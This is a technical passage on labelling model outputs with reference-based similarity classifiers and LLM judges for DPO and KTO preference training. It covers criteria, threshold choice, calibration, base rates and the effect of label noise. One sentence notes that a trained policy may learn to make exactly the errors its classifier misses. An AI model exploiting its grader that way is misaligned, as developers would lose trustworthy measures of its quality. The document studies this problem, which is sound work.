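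The correctness prompt was longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, so the gain might have come from the extra guidance. To separate the two changes, the researchers wrote a short and a long version of each prompt and ran all four with GPT-5 mini. On the 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts had kappas of 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (long), and the correctness prompts had 0.71 and 0.74. The gain came from changing the criterion, and extra guidance on faithfulness, the wrong criterion, made the labels worse.

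Another experiment tested whether added detail causes the false rejections. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shorten 140 answers that both annotators had judged correct, deleting everything except the part that answered the question. People checked the shortened versions and discarded two, leaving 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini wrongly labelled 52.9% of the original answers as hallucinations and 23.2% of the shortened ones.

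One of the answers that passed after being shortened had originally said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The reference was only "Melbourne". Added detail explains a large part of the failures, but not all of them, since almost a quarter of the shortened answers still failed.

A developer cannot simply give a similarity classifier the correctness criterion, because telling D from E takes outside knowledge that small models often lack. Llama-3-8B passed a check on six simple cases, but when it judged with the correctness prompt, it accepted 117 of the 153 wrong answers from Mistral-7B. BEM has about a seventieth of Llama-3-8B's parameters, and neither its input nor its training provides facts about the fire.

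Larger judges have the opposite problem, because they may use outside knowledge when the task is only to compare with a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and wrote an answer to match each. A judge that followed its instructions would accept these false answers because they match the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference. It hardly changed when the false reference agreed with what the judge already believed.

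GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, so newer judges may have largely overcome this problem. With the older judges, a label reflects both equivalence to the reference and correctness, and the developer does not control how much each contributes.

### Why a match is stronger evidence than a mismatch

An output equivalent to a correct reference is also correct, but one that is not equivalent may be either wrong or a correct answer that nobody wrote down. A match should therefore be more reliable evidence of quality than a mismatch is of error.

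Feng and colleagues measured this difference on 624 answers that they used to develop a grading method. A language model that judged each answer as correct or incorrect from the references alone wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

They then drew a new sample from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five question-answering systems, labelled for agreement with reference answers. Two annotators looked up the facts behind 400 answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimated that about 4% of the answers labelled correct in EVOUNA are factually wrong, while about 30% of those labelled incorrect are factually right. If those labels were used as preference data, the factually right answers in the second group would be treated as "undesirable" examples.

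A correct answer can fail to match its reference for several reasons. The reference may be out of date, as with Cleveland, or more specific than the question requires. One system answered "Melbourne" when asked where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The annotators accepted this, but the references listed only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. A reference may also cover only part of the question, such as where a river ends when the question asks where it starts and ends.

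A reasonable answer to an ambiguous question can also differ from the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was annotated as asking who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The policy took it as a question about the characters' names and explained that the boy and the girl have none. The judge accepted this answer despite the reference. The researchers counted that verdict as the judge's only error in 30 answers, though they concede that the answer is hard to fault. A similarity classifier would probably have rejected the answer, and by the researchers' standard that rejection would have been correct.

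Comparing answers more carefully does not make up for an incomplete reference. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers in their development data that were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA but that their annotators judged correct. Language models given only the references assigned these answers mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. With retrieved facts, the means rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

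The advantage of a match depends on whether the two answers really match, and small classifiers are less dependable here. On the new sample, Feng and colleagues calculated the mean score that each method gave to wrong answers, and the mean amount by which its scores for correct answers fell short of 1:

| Method | Mean score of wrong answers | Mean shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
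| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The two trained classifiers, BEM and PEDANTS, err mainly by labelling non-matching answers as matches. They do this often, so a high score from either is much weaker evidence than the 4% figure suggests. Developers who use such a classifier have to deal with its false acceptances as well as the false rejections caused by incomplete references.

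Feng and colleagues built their own grader, FactForm, around this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about what the question asks. It checks other answers against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A language model prepares the note from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. The mean shortfall on correct answers fell from 0.20 for the language model in the table to 0.08 for FactForm, but the mean score of wrong answers rose from 0.03 to 0.07, partly because loosely worded notes can support a wrong answer. Grading cost about a third of a cent per answer, roughly four times as much as judging by the references alone.

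### When the reference is the right target

Some tasks require the output to be faithful to a text. Valjakka and colleagues accept that this is often the intended standard in summarization and in answering from retrieved documents. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article has still gone beyond its source. Similarly, a company that wants its assistant to give the approved refund period may reasonably reject other true statements about refunds.

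This defence covers the source document, though, and not necessarily a reference answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the difference on news summaries in which people had marked each sentence as correct or wrong. They gave a language model different material and counted how many of the 312 correct sentences it flagged as errors:

| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged |
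|---|---|
| Article | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 70% |
| Nothing | 80% |
| Reference summary | 85% |

The reference summaries were good and written by people. Giving the judge one along with the article more than doubled the number of accurate sentences it wrongly flagged. The share of real errors it found also rose, from 84% to 93%, but it was flagging more sentences overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The false flags probably increased because an article has many acceptable summaries that include different facts. A true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference, and the judge then treats it as unsupported.

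These results come from one judge and one collection of summaries, and the gap between the last two rows is small enough to be noise. The results still matter for preference data because a similarity classifier is normally given the reference but not the article.

On questions with a single right answer, the same researchers found the reverse. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of correct answers left alone. The judge scored 0.92 with the reference answer, 0.85 with a background text that contained the relevant facts, and 0.65 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage arises because correct answers in that dataset repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

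Feng and colleagues also concede that complete and current references are hard to improve on. The language model that judged by references alone was more accurate than FactForm on the answers that EVOUNA marks correct. It is therefore worth asking, before labelling, how many different answers a knowledgeable person would accept for each prompt. A mismatch is good evidence of an error if there is only one such answer and the reference contains it, but if there are many, developers need more references or other evidence before they treat a mismatch as a sign of a bad answer.

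The date of the Great Fire is close to the single-answer case. The only other correct date, 12 September in the New Style calendar, can go into the data as a second reference. The program then scores each output against both references and keeps the higher score, as Feng and colleagues did when they ran BEM on questions with several references.

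## Choosing the threshold

A score becomes a label once someone fixes a threshold, written τ (tau). If an output has the score s, its label is

true if s ≥ τ, and false if s < τ.

Raising τ can only change labels from true to false. False acceptances therefore fall or stay the same, and false rejections rise or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but it falls if the outputs relabelled false are correct more often than those still labelled true.

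With token F1 as the score, the five answers about the Great Fire come out like this:

| τ | Labelled true | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, E | none |
| 0.5 | C, D, E | C, E | A |
| 0.65 | C | C | A, D |

No value of τ reproduces the careful person's labels, because C and E score highest and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

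The threshold also determines how many outputs get each label, which matters for KTO. Its loss has a weight for desirable outputs, λ_D, and another for undesirable ones, λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to choose them so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number desirable) / (λ_U × number undesirable) ≤ 1.5.

If half of 1,000 outputs pass and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 1 and 1.5. If a stricter threshold passes only 200, the range becomes 4 to 6. A developer who tries several thresholds has to adjust the weights each time, or the comparison will mix the effect of the labels with that of the imbalance.

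### Conventional thresholds

Many examples of thresholds come from work on hallucination detection, where researchers label answers by comparing them with references, then test whether a detector can predict the labels without seeing the references. A bad threshold distorts the benchmark, but nobody trains a policy on the resulting labels.

ROUGE-L is the most common score in this work. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and uses its length in the token F1 formula in place of the number of shared words. ROUGE-L and token F1 give the same score for each of the five fire answers.

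Valjakka and colleagues list the rules in four 2024 papers, by Duan and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen, Chen and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues. Three newer papers follow the same practice: *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025), *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026), and *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

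| Score | True if | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | above 0.3 | Qiu and Miikkulainen; Fang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L | above 0.5 | Duan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L | at least 0.5 | Yin and colleagues |
| Embedding similarity | above 0.5 | Duan and colleagues |
| Embedding similarity | above 0.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| BLEURT | above 0.5 | Park and colleagues |
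| BLEURT | not stated | Fang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |

The newer papers offer little justification for these numbers. Park and colleagues give 0.5 as an example of "a pre-defined threshold" and cite earlier work for the procedure. Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.3, although they use it only to check results first obtained with a language model as judge. Yin and colleagues do more, repeating their analysis with ROUGE-L at 0.3 and with an entailment model.

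Even the choice between "above" and "at least" can change labels. Output D scores exactly 0.50, so it passes Yin and colleagues' "at least" rule but fails Chen and colleagues' "above" rule. Scores exactly at the threshold are common with short answers, because their scores are ratios of small whole numbers. The two thresholds for embedding similarity are much further apart. With the general-purpose encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested, a threshold of 0.5 would reject hardly any of the copies with a changed fact.

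*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) calls 0.3 the standard threshold for ROUGE and compares the resulting labels with human ones. Most answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were hallucinations, but ROUGE missed many others. When labelling preference data, such a classifier would usually be right to reject an answer, but it would also accept many wrong ones. A language model judge agreed with the human labels much better than ROUGE did.

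The choice of labels can change a detector's score more than the choice of detector does. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with an older one by Park and colleagues on TruthfulQA. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random truthful answer above a random false one, here in percent. With labels from a language model judge, their detector scored 80.9 and the older one 69.5. With labels from ROUGE at a threshold of 0.3, the scores were 94.2 and 91.3. The change of labels raised the older detector's score by 22 points and cut the newer one's lead from 11 points to 3. Zhang and colleagues consider their result robust because their detector stays ahead. The two sets of labels differ in both the measure and the threshold, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

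### What a threshold sweep found

A developer with some human labels can test thresholds across the whole range instead of borrowing one. Valjakka and colleagues did this with the 900 answers they had labelled for factual correctness. For each of the three models that wrote the answers, they raised τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded how well the classifier's labels agreed with the human labels.

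They chose the threshold, τ, in two ways. The "oracle" threshold is the one that agrees best with all 300 answers from a model. Its agreement is too optimistic as a forecast because the same answers are used to choose the threshold and test it. For the cross-validated result, they split the answers into three parts, chose τ on two of them and tested it on the third, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The threshold and error counts in the table come from the oracle version.

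| Score | Answers by | Best τ | Kappa, oracle | Kappa, cross-validated | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 15 of 166 | 70 of 134 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 27 of 186 | 44 of 114 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 6 of 147 | 83 of 153 |
| BERTScore | Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 38 of 166 | 52 of 134 |
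| BERTScore | Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 56 of 186 | 21 of 114 |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 34 of 147 | 54 of 153 |

The best ROUGE-L thresholds are far below the conventional 0.3 and 0.5, and the length of the answers explains most of the difference. If an answer of n words contains a whole reference of r words, in order, then

ROUGE-L = 2r / (n + r).

Any answer longer than 17 words scores below 0.3 on ROUGE-L against the three-word reference "2 September 1666", even if it repeats the date exactly. A 48-word answer that contains the one-word reference "Melbourne" scores 0.04. At a threshold of 0.03, ROUGE-L mostly checks whether a long answer shares a word with a short reference, which helps explain why it accepts 83 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers.

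Length probably also explains why a threshold of 0.3 rejected few correct answers in *The Illusion of Progress*. The answers there must have been much shorter, or the threshold would have rejected many correct ones.

The best threshold for ROUGE-L also depends on which model wrote the answers. It is about half as high for Mistral-7B, whose answers are longer, as for Llama and Gemma. BERTScore's best threshold is nearly the same for all three models, but the balance of its errors differs. At 0.85, it makes more false acceptances than false rejections on Llama's answers, but far more false rejections than false acceptances on Gemma's. Checking the threshold on one model therefore wouldn't show a developer which error to expect on another.

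Every kappa is below 0.5, compared with 0.81 between two people. The cross-validated thresholds were close to the oracle ones, so unstable tuning is not the main cause of the poor agreement. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that these scores reflect a different criterion from the one people use, and that better thresholds would not fix this. The entailment model is an extreme case, since its best threshold was 0.01 for all three models, the lowest value above zero in the sweep.

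None of these scores comes from a classifier trained on answer equivalence. BEM is such a classifier, and its threshold hardly needed tuning on Bulian and colleagues' data. Training with binary cross-entropy pushes a classifier's scores towards probabilities, so 0.5 is at least a reasonable starting point. Tuning still requires labels from people, because labels made by thresholding the same score would reproduce the old threshold.

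### The cost of each error

Choosing the threshold that gives the best agreement weights both kinds of error equally, but developers may have reason to weight them differently. Let c_FA be the loss from a false acceptance and c_FR the loss from a false rejection, in any unit. Let p be the probability that an output is good, given its score.

If the program accepts the output, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) c_FA. If it rejects the output, the expected cost is p c_FR. Accepting is at least as cheap when

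(1 − p) c_FA ≤ p c_FR,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR).

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the program should accept when p is at least 0.5. If a false acceptance is three times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a developer doesn't need to estimate the absolute harm of a bad label.

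The ratio is still hard to choose. A false acceptance may be worse in an assistant that gives drug doses than in one that suggests films. Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice on KTO's weights is a rough guide. Giving desirable outputs slightly more total weight worked best in their experiments, and they suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. For a task such as preventing toxic language, they suggest the reverse. Their advice is about how to weight labelled examples, not about the harm from wrong labels, but it supports varying the ratio with the task.

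The rule also adds up the harm from each error as if the errors were independent. A thousand false acceptances with unrelated mistakes may do less damage than a thousand that all give a date one day late, because the policy can learn to repeat a consistent mistake. A threshold applied to individual scores can't account for this difference.

### Calibration

The cost rule uses p, the probability that an output is good, but the classifier gives a score, s. We can use s in place of p only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the outputs that score about 0.75 are good, and likewise at every other level.

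To test this, developers group the outputs in an audit set by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that people judged good. Suppose an audit of 500 outputs gives these results:

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Good outputs | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 150 | 0.08 | 15 | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 15 | 25% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 19 | 38% |
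| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.71 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 160 | 0.93 | 128 | 80% |

This classifier is overconfident at high scores. An output with a score of 0.75 has little more than an even chance of being good, so a developer who wants p to be at least 0.75 should set τ near 0.9.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and share good, with each group weighted by its size:

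ECE = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |average score − share good|.

The average gap here is 0.10, but this doesn't show where the gaps are, and only those near the threshold matter for labelling. Gaps measured in small groups are also unreliable. In the middle group of 50, random variation alone could shift the share of good outputs by about 13 percentage points either way, so the 12-point gap may be due to chance. In the top group of 160, the margin is about 6 points, so the 13-point gap is very likely real.

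If the scores are poorly calibrated, developers can refit them. Platt scaling, the simplest method, takes the number z that the classifier computes just before its sigmoid and fits two constants, a and b, to the human labels:

p = σ(a z + b).

Refitting the scores leaves the order of the outputs unchanged as long as a is positive, so a developer who needs just one threshold can get the same result by moving τ. The developer only needs to compute the weighted total of errors at each candidate threshold from the audit. If false acceptances count three times as much as false rejections, a threshold of 0.6 gives 72 false acceptances and 49 false rejections, for a weighted total of 3 × 72 + 49 = 265. A threshold of 0.8 gives 32 false acceptances and 89 false rejections, for a total of 185. Calibrated probabilities become useful when the relative weight of the two errors may change later, or when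 the developer wants to treat uncertain outputs separately.

The choice of human labels for the test also matters, because BEM's scores could be perfectly calibrated for equivalence and still badly calibrated for correctness.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Calibration, like precision, depends on the share of the policy's outputs that are good, known as the base rate. If the base rate is π, recall is R and the false acceptance rate is F, then

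precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false acceptance rate, and let it label 1,000 outputs at three base rates:

| Good outputs | Labelled true | Share of these that are good | Labelled false | Share of these that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 180 | 50% | 820 | 99% |
| 300 (30%) | 340 | 79% | 660 | 95% |
| 800 (80%) | 740 | 97% | 260 | 69% |

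At a base rate of 30%, the classifier accepts 270 good outputs and 70 bad ones. At 10%, it accepts 90 of each, so an output labelled true is as likely to be bad as good. KTO's weights make this worse. By the rule above, with λ_U at 1, λ_D should be at least 1.9 at the 30% base rate and at least 4.6 at the 10% base rate, so bad outputs labelled true get more weight when they make up a larger share of the true labels.

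Base rates vary this much in practice. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, the same three models correctly answered about 28% of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of the TriviaQA questions. The classifier in the table would have a precision of 78% on HotpotQA and 95% on TriviaQA.

If training succeeds, the base rate of good outputs rises, and "false" labels become less reliable than "true" ones. At a base rate of 80%, almost a third of the outputs labelled "false" are good. A developer who checked the classifier at the start, when 95% of the outputs labelled "false" were bad, would not expect this in a later round.

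When the base rate of good outputs changes, Bayes' rule gives the new threshold, provided that the scores of good outputs, and of bad ones, keep the same distributions. The odds that an output with a given score is good change in proportion to the odds that any output is good. If the scores were calibrated when 30% of outputs were good, a score of 0.75 meant odds of 3 to 1. If the base rate falls to 10%, the overall odds drop from 3:7 to 1:9, and the same score now means a probability of only 0.44. To keep accepting only outputs with at least a 0.75 probability of being good, the developer has to raise τ to 0.92. If the base rate rises to 80%, τ should fall to 0.24.

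This correction fails if the outputs change in ways that affect the score, such as by getting longer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO made responses much longer when they applied it without first fine-tuning the model on worked examples, while KTO kept the average length about the same. A ROUGE-L threshold set before such a DPO run would reject far more correct answers afterwards. The policy may also learn to make the kinds of error that the classifier misses, which would raise the false acceptance rate even if τ stayed the same.

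Developers who label one batch of outputs and train on it once avoid most of this problem. Those who sample new outputs from the trained policy need fresh human labels each round to check the threshold.

Another option is to fix the share of true labels and set τ to the value that produces it. Park and colleagues similarly constrain the labels they give to unmarked answers for their detector, so that the proportion of truthful answers matches that in a small labelled sample. If the proportion is exactly right, the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections are equal, because each bad output labelled true takes the place of a good one. But their samples contain only 32 or 64 answers. If 30% of the answers are truthful, the proportion in a sample of 32 can be off by 16 percentage points.

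### Discarding the uncertain outputs

A developer does not have to label every output. With two thresholds, the program labels outputs scoring above the upper one true and those scoring below the lower one false, and discards the rest. *Less Data, Better Alignment* uses this method.

The cost rule extends to this case. Let d be the cost of losing an output. Discarding is cheaper than accepting when (1 − p) c_FA > d, and cheaper than rejecting when p c_FR > d. The program should therefore

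accept if p ≥ 1 − d/c_FA, and reject if p ≤ d/c_FR.

With c_FA = 3, c_FR = 1 and d = 0.3, the rule accepts at 0.9 and above, rejects at 0.3 and below, and discards everything between. The discard band narrows as d grows, and the two thresholds meet at 0.75 when d = 0.75. When outputs are easy to generate, d is small, so a wide band makes sense.

In the audit of 500 outputs, a single threshold at a score of 0.6 produces 121 wrong labels, or 24%. If the developer accepts outputs scoring 0.8 or above, rejects those below 0.4 and discards the rest, 370 outputs remain and 62 of their labels are wrong, or 17%. Most of these remaining errors are confident. For example, if the classifier gives output C a score of 0.99, no reasonable discard range will remove it.

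Experiments by Park and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. After a first round of training, their detector labels new answers and keeps only those with the most certain labels. It bases these labels on a language model's internal state, not on a comparison with references. On TriviaQA, the labels in the smallest selection were all correct, but with so few examples AUROC was only 78.3. With 128 answers, 89% of the labels were correct and AUROC rose to 84.0. In the largest selection, label accuracy fell to 87% and AUROC to 81.0. On TruthfulQA, label accuracy fell much further, from 100% to 82%, but AUROC stayed between 83.5 and 84.7. Cleaner labels are therefore not always worth the loss of data, and the best width of the band has to be found by experiment.

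KTO may work well even when many examples are discarded. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly removed up to 90% of the desirable examples, adjusted the weights, and still got a better model than with DPO. This doesn't justify a very strict single threshold, which would not only leave few outputs labelled desirable but also label the good outputs it rejected as undesirable. The experiment removed examples entirely, as a band does, but a band doesn't remove them at random. If the classifier tends to give unusual wording intermediate scores, correct answers like A will be discarded more often than those that copy the reference.

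A gentler method is to keep the uncertain outputs but give them less weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested giving more weight to examples with high-magnitude scores, but did not test this.

### Best against worst

The common way to make DPO pairs is to take the highest- and lowest-scoring of N outputs, which requires no threshold. Only the order of the scores matters, so it does no harm if the classifier is overconfident or scores every answer to a particular question too low.

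The drawback is that every prompt yields a pair, whether or not its outputs differ in quality. If the policy answers the fire question only with A and D, token F1 makes D the chosen output and A the rejected one, although both are good. Even a perfect classifier cannot prevent this. If each output is good with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N are good or all N are bad is

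p^N + (1 − p)^N.

| Good outputs | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% |
| 30% | 58% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 1% |

The figures for 90% are the same as for 10%, so a very good policy produces as many of these pairs as a very poor one. Real figures will be higher because answers to the same question are not independent. At the extreme, a policy that always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong never produces a useful pair, however many outputs the developer samples.

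Fang and colleagues rank the steps of each reasoning trace, the text that some models write before their final answer, by how strongly the model attends to them when it finishes the answer. They use the top share of steps as examples of informative steps and the bottom share as examples of noise, and discard the middle. Performance was best when each share was 20% to 25%, which leaves out at least half the steps. With one detector, AUROC was 82.2 at 10%, 87.3 at 20% and 86.1 at 40%, while other detectors showed a less regular pattern. Because the selection is relative, a trace that contained only informative steps would still supply examples of noise, as with pairs of outputs.

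Sampling more outputs makes a mixed set more likely, but it also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If all eight outputs for a hard question are bad and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 57%. Best-against-worst selection would choose one of the eight even if none passed. A developer can require the chosen output to score above an upper threshold and the rejected one below a lower threshold, and drop the prompt otherwise. This removes many of the empty comparisons, but the thresholds need the same human labels and regular checks as before.

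## What training on the labels does to a model

During training, each label slightly changes the policy's weights. DPO and KTO calculate this change differently, so the same wrong label can do more damage under one than the other. The damage also depends on whether the wrong labels share a pattern, such as favouring long outputs.

### The two losses

Both methods start from the same quantity. For a prompt x and an output y, let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy produces y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the frozen starting model produces it. Then

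r(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

measures how much more likely training has made the output. It is 0 before training, 0.69 once the output has become twice as likely, and negative if the output has become less likely.

The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]),

where σ is the same sigmoid function that the classifier uses. If A is the chosen output and C the rejected one, the loss falls as A gains probability relative to C. The constant β, often set to 0.1, controls how far the policy moves. At that value, the loss starts at 0.69 and reaches 0.13 when the difference in r is 20. With a larger β, a smaller difference is enough, so the policy stays closer to the frozen starting model.

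The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even when both outputs become less likely, as long as C loses probability faster than A.

KTO has no second output to compare with, so it compares r(y) with a reference point, z₀:

desirable output: L = λ_D [1 − σ(β (r(y) − z₀))]

undesirable output: L = λ_U [1 − σ(β (z₀ − r(y)))]

Developers adjust the weights λ_D and λ_U when there are unequal numbers of true and false labels. The reference point, z₀, measures how far the policy has drifted overall from the frozen starting model. To estimate it, the program matches each prompt in a batch with an output that belongs to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the policy made all kinds of output more likely, z₀ would rise too and the loss would not improve. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, the trained model scored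 4.0 percentage points lower on mathematics word problems and 3.6 points lower on hard reasoning tasks.

### How one wrong label changes the update

The size of an update depends on the slope of the loss. Let m be the whole expression inside the sigmoid. It is positive if the policy has already moved in the direction of the label, and negative if it has moved the other way. The slope with respect to m is 1 − σ(m) for DPO and, with λ at 1, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) for KTO:

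| m | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The columns are best read downwards, since developers usually train KTO with a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

Suppose the classifier scores C above A, so that "3 September 1666" becomes the chosen output and the correct answer, A, becomes the rejected one. At the start of training m is 0, and this reversed pair moves the policy just as far as the correct pair would, but in the opposite direction. Later, if other examples have taught the policy to favour A, m might be 2 for the correct pair and therefore −2 for the reversed one. DPO then gives the reversed pair a slope of 0.88 and the correct pair 0.12, so the wrong label moves the policy about seven times as strongly.

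KTO gives both the same slope, 0.10, and almost ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the policy has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on the update shrinks towards zero as r(y) becomes extreme in either direction. They point out that a desirable example with a very negative r(y) may be mislabelled, in which case ignoring it helps, or it may be correct but hard to learn, in which case the policy doesn't learn something it needed. They therefore expect DPO to work better on clean preference data and KTO on noisy data.

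They also tested a version of KTO with a logarithm in its loss, as in DPO, which keeps the slope high for labels that contradict the policy. It scored 11.0 points lower than standard KTO on the mathematics problems and 9.4 lower on the reasoning tasks. The test did not vary the number of wrong labels, so resistance to noise is only one possible reason for the difference. KTO also offers no protection at the start of training, when m is 0 for every example and a wrong label has its maximum effect.

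Contradictory labels show another difference. Suppose the data contain many copies of the pair A and C, and a share p of them correctly has A as the chosen output. DPO settles where the opposing updates balance, at σ(m) = p. By then the odds of A against C have grown by a factor of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With β at 0.1 and 80% of the copies correct, the factor is about a million. With 55% correct, it is only about 7, so a policy that was ten times as likely to produce C as A before training would still favour C afterwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the general result, and also prove that a KTO update on the same data moves the policy towards the majority's choice if λ_D and λ_U are equal.

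DPO's early updates also favour the majority label, but KTO has no point at which opposing labels balance and the updates stop. If a share p of the labels on an output are true, their combined slope under KTO is (2p − 1)σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which has the same sign for every m. KTO therefore acts like a majority vote on each output, which helps if the classifier is usually right about that kind of output. Token F1 always scores C above A, so every copy of the pair would be labelled wrongly and neither method could correct the error.

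A label also applies to the whole output. An output's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so when KTO correctly makes C less likely, it also makes "September" and "1666" less likely, although both are right. DPO avoids some of this because any opening words that two outputs share cancel out of the difference. When the label is wrong, the same cancellation focuses training on the error. Token F1 scores E, which has the fire starting in St Paul's Cathedral, above D, which has it starting in Pudding Lane. Both begin "2 September 1666, in", so the policy learns nothing about the date from this pair, and training only makes the false location more likely.

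### Random errors mostly slow learning

Over many outputs, the effect of wrong labels depends on two rates, the false acceptance rate ρ_FA and the false rejection rate ρ_FR. Let true quality be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let the label be 1 for true and 0 for false. If the errors depend on nothing except quality, then

expected label = ρ_FA + (1 − ρ_FA − ρ_FR) × true quality.

In the first audit set, the false acceptance rate is 20% and the false rejection rate is 10%, so the expected label is 0.9 for a good output and 0.2 for a bad one. The difference, 0.7, is the factor in brackets, usually written J. J is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels assigned by coin toss.

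KTO's updates shrink by the same factor. With equal weights and the same m, correct labels push each good output up by 1 unit and each bad one down by 1. With the audit's error rates, the average good output goes up by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units and the average bad one goes down by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap between them still grows, but by 1.4 units instead of 2, which is 70% as fast.

Unequal weights can change this. In the harder audit set, where only 10 of the 100 outputs are good, the classifier labels 27 outputs true and 73 false. With λ_U at 1, the recommended range for λ_D is about 2.7 to 4.1. At λ_D = 4, the upward pushes on bad outputs (4 × 0.2) cancel the downward ones (1 × 0.8). Training still makes good outputs more likely, but it no longer makes bad ones less likely.

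Most of the experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new outputs and a checker scores them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such checkers. Many of the studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Subtracting the average removes the constant ρ_FA, and the remaining differences in quality are again multiplied by J. Theory therefore predicts slower learning when J is above 0, no learning when J is 0, and collapse when J is below 0.

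A policy can still improve when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. In an experiment by Lv that the survey describes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. The formula therefore does not predict every outcome.

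J is also not always enough to compare two classifiers. In Rad's experiments on code generation, a policy trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Plesner found that reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of the prompts left the best validation score within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A similarity classifier can make both kinds of error, because a bad reference affects every output for its prompt, while odd wording affects only the output that contains it.

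DPO and KTO usually make only one or a few passes through a fixed set of labels. A policy that learns at 70% of the normal speed will probably perform worse at the end of such a run, because training stops before it can catch up.

### Errors tied to a feature teach the feature

The noise model assumes that two bad outputs are equally likely to get through. Suppose instead that the classifier is more generous to long outputs. Half the outputs are long, and half of each group are good:

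| | Long outputs | Short outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs labelled true | 95% | 85% |
| Bad outputs labelled true | 35% | 5% |
| All outputs labelled true | 65% | 45% |

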